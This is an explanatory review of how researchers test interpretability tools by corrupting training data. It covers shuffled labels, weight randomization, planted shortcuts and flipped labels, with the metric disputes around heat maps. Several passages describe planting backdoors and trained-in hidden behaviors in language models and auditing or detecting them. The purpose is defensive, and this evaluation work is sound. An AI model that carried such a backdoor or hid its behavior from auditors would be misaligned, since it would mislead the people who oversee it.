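# Testing whether analysis tools respond to deliberately corrupted training data

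## What is a corrupted-data test, and how should a good tool respond to one?

A corrupted-data test checks the software that researchers use to analyze trained machine-learning models. The researchers damage some training data in a way they choose, train a model on it, and see whether the tool's output reflects the damage. They do this because they have no known correct explanation of the model's behavior to compare with the tool's output. A neural network is a mathematical function that can have many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and an automatic procedure sets them. Someone could read every one of these numbers and still not know why the network classified one X-ray as cancerous and another as healthy.

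Analysis tools often produce explanations that look convincing, but this is weak evidence that they are right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several popular tools for explaining image classifiers with that of an edge detector, a classical filter that traces outlines without using a model. The pictures looked strikingly alike. When an explanation looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the tool or the model has failed, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note a similar difficulty with language models in *Would this change your answer?*. The true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

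Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give a medical example. Suppose a set of X-rays comes from a general hospital and a cancer center, and the cancer center prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Because that center sees far more cancer, a network can score well by looking for the timestamp. Doctors would want a tool that exposes this, but nobody can test the tool on the real images because nobody knows which artifacts it should find. If researchers add the timestamp themselves, they know one thing that a correct explanation must contain, but they still do not know what else the network does.

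### Training, and three kinds of tool

An image classifier learns from training examples, each of which pairs an image with a label such as "dog". The loss measures how badly the network's output misses the label. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses z for an example with input x and label y, θ for the network's weights, and L(z, θ) for the loss on that example. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss over all n examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A language model learns from text by the same procedure, with the next word as the label. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific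 dataset. Researchers usually plant faults in language models by fine-tuning, because training a large model from scratch costs too much.

A feature attribution tool scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a prediction. For an image, the tool can give each pixel a score and display the scores as a heat map. The simplest method takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input instead of the weights. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a small increase in x₁ changes the output by w₁ times that amount. In a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, and most of the better-known tools modify it in some way.

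Training data attribution traces an output back to the training examples that contributed to it. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a spectrum of methods. At one end, researchers retrain the model on many subsets of the data and record what changes, which is direct but takes a lot of compute. At the other end, they estimate the effect of retraining from gradients. The best-known estimate is the influence function, an old idea from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks. It uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to approximate how the loss on a test input would change if one training example were removed.

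*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. The auditor can be a person or, as in that paper, another language model. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, for instance by supplying the first words of a reply and recording how the model continues. White-box tools also read or change the model's internals. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks the network's internal activity into many features that people can try to name. Poisoning detectors look more narrowly for signs that someone slipped harmful examples into the training data, often to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

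### How researchers run the test

The tester first chooses a fault, which must be one the tool could reasonably find. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter: the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs that arrive after training. Corrupted-data tests use faults in the training data, but the amount of corruption can vary widely. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) separates partial corruption, where each image receives a random label with some probability p, from fully random labels, which have no relation to the images. Standard networks fitted even the fully random labels perfectly. The label-shuffling test depends on this result because it needs a network that has trained successfully on data that contains nothing to learn about the task.

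The researchers then train the corrupted model and a clean control with the same architecture and training settings but undamaged data. For *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 language models with backdoors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a matched control for every configuration on the same data mixture without the poisoned examples. One control is often too few, because random factors in training, such as the initial weights, make networks differ even when their data is identical. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) therefore used 12 normal image networks that differed only in their random seeds. Comparing a tool's output across the 12 shows how much it varies when nothing is wrong.

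Before anyone runs the tool, the researchers have to confirm that the corruption changed the model's behavior. In the hospital example the network might ignore the timestamp and go by the tumor, as a doctor would, and a heat map with no color on the timestamp would then be correct. Each fault needs its own check:

- For shuffled labels, Adebayo and colleagues trained each network in their 2018 experiment until its accuracy on the training set passed 95%, while its accuracy on new images stayed at the level of guessing.
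- For a planted shortcut, the 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues put every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then tested the network on backgrounds with no animal in them. It gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time.
- For hidden behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their altered language models with the original and found the intended behavior stronger in every one.
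- For backdoors, Hughes and colleagues measured how often the bad behavior occurred with the trigger and without it.

Passing such a check may not establish which answer is right. In the birds-and-dogs experiment, one of the two reference answers was a heat map that highlighted only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. Since such a network can use either the background or the animal, a heat map that highlights the bird is not clearly wrong.

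Their own design closes this gap by making the original content of the image less useful for predicting the label. In a dataset with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a watermark that follows the new labels. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 80% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, a network that scores 95% must be using the watermark, since nothing else in the image carries information about the label. Ground truth in this field is rarely firmer. However, the dataset is artificial, because real labels are rarely unrelated to everything else in the image.

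Finally, the researchers run the tool on both models with the same inputs and settings and measure the difference. For heat maps, Zhou and colleagues compute the share of the total score that falls on the altered region. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditor submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior and have a language model judge whether any of them is right. The tool does not need access to the control. Hughes and colleagues let their detectors use the model's weights and knowledge of the behavior that worries the auditor, but not training data or a clean model for comparison, because a real auditor could not count on having either.

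What counts as a good response depends on the fault.

| Corruption | What researchers do to the training data | How a good tool should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Permute all the labels at random | Heat maps for the same inputs differ clearly from those of the clean control |
| Flipped labels | Give a chosen fraction of examples a wrong label | Training data attribution ranks the mislabeled examples above the correct ones |
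| Planted shortcut | Add a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task | The heat map falls on the added feature when the model relies on it |
| Poisoned subset | Insert a small group of examples that causes a particular behavior | Training data attribution traces the behavior to those examples, and a poisoning detector flags the model |
| Trained-in hidden behavior | Fine-tune on demonstrations or descriptions of the behavior | The audit names the behavior, and does not name it for a model that lacks it |

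Researchers can require the least of a tool when the labels are shuffled. Nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like for a network that has memorized random labels, so they can only require that it differ from the control's. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such networks still learn properties of the images, enough that the training sometimes helps them on a later task. A tool that shows these shared properties in both models is accurate, so how much the maps should differ is partly a matter of judgment.

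### Change, detection, localization and false alarms

Papers use different standards for success on these tests, and a tool can meet one but fail another. The weakest standard requires only that the output change when the data change, so a program that printed random noise would meet it.

A tool detects corruption when someone can tell from its output that a model or dataset is corrupted. For this, the output must change by more than it ordinarily varies between clean models. Denain and Steinhardt, who call their tests a form of "counterauditing", score each model by how far its visualizations are from those of the normal networks. They count a corrupted model as detected only if it scores higher than every normal one.

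Localization means identifying which inputs or training examples the corruption involves. In the hospital case, a tool detects the fault if it flags the network as abnormal, and localizes it if it picks out the images with timestamps. With detection alone, an engineer knows to distrust the model but not what to repair. A tool that ranks training examples by suspicion always puts something at the top, even when all the data are clean, so a good ranking on corrupted data does not show that the tool could have detected the corruption unprompted.

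A false alarm is a report of a fault that is not there, so the false-alarm rate can only be measured on clean models. The choice of clean models matters. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the detector computes a score from the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, and the alarm threshold is the highest score among a group of clean models. Two other clean models scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold because they were trained more gently, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) a quarter of the usual one. A rescaling step reduced the false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. For one of the language models in the paper, though, the threshold comes from a single clean model, which is very little evidence about how clean models vary.

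A fault that nobody planted may still be in the model. Hughes and colleagues test one search method on some 24,000 candidate strings plus the planted trigger, and they count any other string that scores highly as a false positive. Such a string may really make the model misbehave, so a false alarm about the planted fault could still be a true finding about another weakness.

### Reading an AUC

Many of these papers summarize a tool's performance with the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, it is the fraction of pairs, each made of one flipped-label example and one clean example, in which the tool gives the flipped one a higher suspicion score. Suppose three flipped examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes nine pairs. The flipped examples at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three clean ones, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The flipped example therefore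 scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted item scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The measure is common in medicine. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains that it expresses how well a test separates the sick from the healthy across every possible cut-off. That is convenient for comparing tools, but someone using a tool has to pick a single cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 catches two flipped labels and raises one false alarm, while a cut-off of 0.65 catches the same two and raises none.

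A tool with a high AUC can also rank many clean examples above the bad ones when corruption is rare. With 10 bad examples among 10,000 and an AUC of 0.95, the average bad example has about 500 clean ones ranked above it. A person who checks the list from the top may read for a long time before finding a bad example.

### Why randomizing a model's weights is a different test

The 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues introduced the label-shuffling test and a second test that people often confuse with it. In the second test, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and run the tool again, without corrupting any data or doing any further training. If the heat map stays the same, it cannot have depended on the values of the weights.

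Later work has applied the same idea beyond heat maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar for both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects further cases and takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends comparing findings on a trained network with those on a randomized one as a routine statistical test.

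Randomizing a network's weights takes little compute and catches tools whose output doesn't depend on the model. But it leaves a network that has learned nothing, while one trained on shuffled labels has gone through full training and fits its data. Only retraining on corrupted data can therefore distinguish a tool that responds to learning in general from one that responds to what the network learned from the labels. A tool could pass the weight test because its output tracks the visual patterns that any trained network picks up, and still produce the same heat map whether the labels were right or random.

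Both passes and failures on the weight test can also be misleading. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a tool can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. It cites Integrated Gradients, a popular heat-map method that fails when researchers discard the plus and minus signs of its scores but passes when they keep them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the weight test and the label-shuffling test as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be of no use for the job at hand.

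## Do heat maps change when a model is trained on shuffled labels?

Some heat maps change a great deal and others barely change, and researchers may judge a method differently depending on how they compare the maps. Most of the evidence goes back to Adebayo and colleagues, who call label shuffling the data randomization test. They give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heat maps look the same as those from a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps don't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

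Adebayo and colleagues used two collections of small grayscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). On each, they trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and a simpler network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. With the true MNIST labels, these networks classified 99.2% and 98.7% of new images correctly. The researchers then made heat maps of the same test images for the networks trained on true labels and for the versions that had memorized shuffled labels.

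### How each method makes a heat map

All the methods start from S, the network's score for a class such as "zero", and the gradient of S with respect to the image x.

- The gradient method uses ∂S/∂x directly. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the map less grainy.
- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value: x × ∂S/∂x.
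- Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline x̄, usually a black image. It fades from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two: (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.
- Guided backpropagation alters the calculation of the gradient itself. Software computes a gradient by working backward from the output, layer by layer. Many of the units it passes are ReLUs, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back, so only positive influences survive.
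- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse images called feature maps. It averages the gradient of S over each feature map, uses these averages as weights to add the maps together, and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

### What happened to each method

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the model was trained on random labels. GradCAM's maps also changed and became more disconnected. Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and GradCAM as passing both this test and their weight test.

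"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail this test. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the network had learned nothing about digits. Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell between passing and failing. Many of their scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit stayed visible. An analyst could easily have taken these maps for real explanations.

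The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. A value of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. They applied SSIM only in the weight test, on maps of ordinary photographs, because they considered the MNIST images too artificial for it.

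Adebayo and colleagues calibrated these metrics against random noise, not against a second network trained on the true labels. Gradient maps are noisy, so two networks trained on the true labels might also give weakly correlated maps.

### Why some maps barely change

Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. The random filters that respond to a small patch of the image form a faint copy of that patch when averaged together. The ordinary gradient adds these filters with random plus and minus signs, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms, so the copies accumulate, and with enough filters the map approaches the input image, whichever class it is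 supposed to explain.

In a network trained on real photographs, the recovery is only partial because trained filters ignore patches without edges. The map still depends very little on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice, but the change made the network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

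Gradient times input and integrated gradients keep the image visible because they give a black pixel a score of zero whatever its gradient is. On MNIST, the background therefore stays blank and the digit stands out. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, measured how much similarity this creates. They multiplied MNIST images by pairs of unrelated random vectors and compared the products by absolute value. Even when they counted only non-black pixels, the average rank correlation was about 0.42.

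An invented image with four pixels shows what the multiplication does, and how the choice of metric can decide the verdict.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradient, true labels | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gradient, shuffled labels | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gradient times input, true labels | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input, shuffled labels | 0 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.20 |

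With absolute values, both maps rank pixel 3 first, pixel 4 second and the two black pixels last. The rank correlation is +1, so the method fails the test completely. With the signs kept, the true-label map still ranks pixel 3 first, but the shuffled-label map ranks the black pixels first and pixel 3 last. The correlation is −1, so the method passes. The absolute values of the gradients alone have a correlation of 0.4, so multiplying by the input raises it to +1.

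### The dispute over metrics

Sundararajan and Taly were responding to an early version of the weight test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published as *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. That version reported a correlation of nearly 1 between the integrated gradients of trained and randomized networks on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients, attributed the high correlation to taking absolute values and including the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and score zero in every map. Even two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

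The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues then reported both versions of the correlation. The exchange was about random weights, but the same arithmetic applies to shuffled labels because it doesn't depend on how the second network was produced.

Both versions are defensible. The sign shows whether a pixel counted for or against the class, but many heat maps show only the strength of each score, which is what the absolute values measure. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and they say they have not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy.

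Multiplying by the input is also defensible. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) notes that people who work with linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what the feature contributed. By that standard, a black pixel contributes nothing compared with a black baseline. But seeing a digit in the map doesn't show that the network has learned about digits.

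Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input image. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the maps with the multiplication still showed the digit, while those without it looked random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing both versions to see how much of a map is just the image.

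They also trained BERT, a language model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, once with true labels and once with random ones, and the highlighted words looked quite different in the two models. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers add up the scores over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible shape that could show through in the heat map, as a digit's shape can in an image. A method that seems to work poorly on images may therefore work well on text. For both images and text, though, they judged the label-shuffling results by looking at examples and gave no similarity scores between the maps.

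Similarity metrics still give conflicting results in recent work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image network and compared heat maps from a new method, SplitLRP, before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00, which would mean that nothing had changed, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

### How much should the maps change?

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a heat map for a network trained on random labels should not highlight the parts of the image that matter for the original task. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly expect a good method to give maps with low similarity for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, since the first has learned meaningful features and the second has only memorized its training data.

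But to memorize an arbitrary label for each training image, a network must still tell the images apart, and MNIST images differ only in the handwritten digit. An accurate map of what this network uses would therefore highlight the digit's strokes, much like an accurate map of a network trained on the correct labels.

The two networks also resemble each other in their first layer. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* found that first-layer filters come to vary along the same directions as small patches of the training images. The paper proves this for idealized data with random labels and shows it experimentally on real photographs with true or random labels. The labels probably have little effect on the first layer because a patch of three by three pixels carries almost no information about what the whole image shows. Later layers specialize in the particular labels.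 If this holds for the networks in the 2018 experiment, guided backpropagation should change less than GradCAM, because guided backpropagation depends heavily on early filters, while GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer. The results fit that prediction, though other explanations could fit them as well.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the weight test on related grounds, arguing that the choice of task may be causing the failures. If an image contains one centered object, a random network's map may highlight the object because nothing else is there, and the trained network's map should highlight it too. The maps then match even if the tool works perfectly. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

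To remove the confounding, they designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of classes, here the espresso. For networks not trained on the task, the maps gave positive scores to both halves. After training, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso, so guided backpropagation passed this test after failing the original one.

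This is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues. They found that guided backpropagation hardly depends on the chosen class within one network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that had learned different things. Training can change which patches the filters let through, and guided backpropagation shows that change.

Yona and Greenfeld say they did not study shuffled labels. Their argument seems to apply at least as strongly to them, because a network that memorizes MNIST has a reason to use the digit. A fairer label-shuffling test could use their paired photographs. A network trained on true labels can ignore the baboon, while one trained on shuffled labels could use either half to recognize a training image, so the maps ought to differ.

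### Noise passes the test

Random noise gets close to the best possible score on this test, because any two noise maps are unrelated. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* proves a version of this for SSIM, showing that statistically unrelated maps bring the expected SSIM close to its minimum. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the gradient method does so well. The score alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the model and how much from noise in the method. This problem applies equally to tests with shuffled labels, because it lies in how the change is measured.

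The paper's other main objection applies only partly to label shuffling. The usual weight test randomizes a network from the output downward, which leaves the early layers intact until the end. If those layers discard the information from a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map must keep showing the patch as irrelevant. With label shuffling, researchers retrain the whole network, but its early layers may still end up similar for the reasons given above.

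The same paper compared the weight test with a more direct check. The researchers replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than all three on the weight test. Some of that advantage could come from the blurring, which removes the edges that guided backpropagation tends to highlight. Still, the result casts doubt on ranking methods by how much their maps change. The researchers recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization had an effect. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) have since proposed fixes to the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

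### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They trained one detector on correctly labeled sonar images of marine debris. For the corrupted version, they randomized the class labels and added noise to the positions of the boxes around the objects, so the results reflect both kinds of corruption. They compared maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

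All the maps changed, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods failed. Guided backpropagation passed too, so its failure on MNIST does not hold for every network and dataset. But the standard was lenient, since they judged the maps by eye and for many objects only the texture and overall intensity differed. They also rescale every map to its own minimum and maximum before displaying it, so a user would not see a change in overall intensity.

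### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Label shuffling is now common in research on language models, but researchers usually shuffle the labels used to train a probe and leave the model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model's answer is correct. Shuffling its labels tests whether the probe could have scored well with any labels, but cannot show whether it would respond to a model trained on corrupted data.

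Probes generally pass this test, with performance falling to about chance when the labels are shuffled. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested probes with three possible answers on 13 language models. With real labels their accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91, and with shuffled labels it averaged 0.332, which is chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for correct answers to medical questions had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. Picking the best layer for each model, though, raised the shuffled probes' AUC to as much as 0.622, so searching many layers can make chance look like a weak signal.

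Some probes fail the shuffled-label test. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used a probe on recordings of brain activity to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from people with frontotemporal dementia. The probe's AUC was 0.670, but roughly one in ten label shuffles gave an AUC at least as high, so the result could easily be luck.

The medical paper's shuffling test does not establish its conclusion that the probe detects correctness rather than a spurious pattern. If correct answers tended to be shorter, a probe that measured only length would also do well with real labels and fall to chance with shuffled ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the control more carefully, as a test of whether performance depends on the match between labels and internal activity.

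Fewer studies corrupt the model's own training data. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) comes close, using a language model that other researchers had trained on sentences with scrambled word order. In a normal model, the paper's probes recover the grammatical link between two words less well as the distance between them grows. In the model trained on scrambled sentences, the probes' performance barely changed with distance, and the estimated effect of distance was less than 1% of its normal size. The texts and probes were the same for both models, so the pattern must have come from what the normal model had learned.

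Recent checks of sparse autoencoders randomize the model's weights, as Heap and colleagues did, or parts of the autoencoder itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that restricted either the features or their activity to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for how easily the features could be interpreted, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behavior. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of them.

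*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. This would also complicate a label-shuffling test, because most of the features would differ between a clean and a corrupted model even if the corruption had no effect.

### What a failure rules out

Every tool ignores some changes to the model or the data, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude only that a user should reject a tool for jobs that depend on a change it ignores. Someone who wants to know why a network links a scan to a diagnosis cannot use a map that stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses. The same map might still be good enough for outlining objects. Given the objections about MNIST, a failure is convincing only on a task where the correct maps for the true-label and shuffled-label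 models would visibly differ.

Passing the shuffled-label test shows only that a method's heat maps changed along with the labels. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that no such test can validate a heat-map method for every model and task. To find out whether a map highlights the right pixels, researchers need a fault whose location they know.

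## Can explanations of single predictions expose a planted shortcut or a wrong label?

Explanations of single predictions often expose a planted shortcut if the user already suspects it and examines an input that contains it. They do much worse when the user doesn't know what to look for, and heat maps have done little to reveal wrong training labels. Most of this evidence comes from two papers led by Julius Adebayo, one from 2020 on faults the researchers know about and one from 2022 on shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

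Test images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026), so test accuracy stays high and an engineer often has no reason to suspect a shortcut.

### A known shortcut in images

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues used 15 methods to make heat maps for their birds-and-dogs network, which could classify an image from its sky or bamboo background alone. They compared each map with two reference maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. The strict reference highlights only the background. The relaxed reference is the strict one weighted by the heat map that the same method gives for the background alone.

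All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed reference, while random noise scored close to zero. Against the strict reference, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored only 0.063 and 0.075. Those two variants had scored 0.89 and 0.98 against the relaxed reference, the latter being the highest score of any method. The relaxed reference contains the method's own output, so a method can do well just by giving a similar map with and without the animal. Similar maps are consistent with a network that relies on the background, but the high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, especially as the paper gives no matching scores for a clean control.

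### Known shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed a stricter test for text classifiers. They copy some texts from a real dataset, such as movie reviews, and insert artificial tokens that appear nowhere else in the data. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The inserted tokens alone determine the label of each copy. Adding the copies makes the dataset 20% larger. The researchers use three kinds of shortcut:

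- Single token: one token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the second and third kinds, they also insert single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone does not predict the label.

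They then check that the network uses the shortcut, using a test set where every text contains it. A network trained on the mixed data has to classify almost every text correctly, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. A network trained on the original data has to do no better than chance, and all scored 50%. The second check shows that the rest of the text doesn't indicate the label, much as the watermark test by Zhou and colleagues does for images.

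The score is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear at the top of the method's ranking. The top means the first place for a one-token shortcut and the first two places for a two-token shortcut. The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, on three datasets.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
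|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction. The first two rows use the same gradients but differ in how they reduce each token's gradient, which is a list of numbers, to one score. With BERT, taking the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares) finds nearly every planted token, while taking the average misses more than half. The average probably does badly because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues note that another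 group had used the average and found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

The results also don't carry over from one network or shortcut to another. Gradient times input scores perfectly on single-token shortcuts in an LSTM but poorly on every shortcut in BERT. The gradient has a precision of about 0.5 on two-token shortcuts in an LSTM, which is what a method would score if it always found one token and missed the other. A developer who saw only half of the rule might not understand it.

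Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a much rarer shortcut. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify movie reviews after putting one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name. Even so, swapping in the name associated with the opposite label lowered average accuracy from 77% to 44%.

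They then measured how well each method's scores distinguished the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution, did better than integrated gradients. Attention heads are parts of the network that move information between words. The new method finds the heads whose output pushes the prediction most strongly toward one label, then traces that push back to individual words. When the researchers switched these heads off, a misleading name reduced accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, so much of the shortcut seems to depend on them.

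The random name is a useful control because a tool that highlights every actor would fail. But Eshuijs and colleagues knew that the shortcut was a name and developed their method by studying it, so the method may do less well on other shortcuts.

### Heat maps of mislabeled examples

To test whether heat maps expose wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the birds-and-dogs training set. They then compared heat maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained on it with the correct label and the other with the wrong label. The maps looked alike, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person who saw only the map from the network trained with the wrong label would have no reason to doubt that label.

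As with shuffled labels, a network that has memorized a photograph of a dog as a "bird" may well use the dog to recognize the photograph. A map that shows only how strongly each pixel counted, and not for which class, could then look the same whether the label was right or wrong and still be accurate.

The network may also have ignored many of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If the researchers measured this against the labels as given, the network could still have predicted the true class for up to two-thirds of the flipped examples, and its maps for those examples should look normal. The paper doesn't separate the wrong labels the network learned from those it ignored. Tools that rank training examples by influence are better suited to finding wrong labels, because they score the examples themselves.

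### Do people act on what the maps show?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a heat map produced with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the company should sell the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

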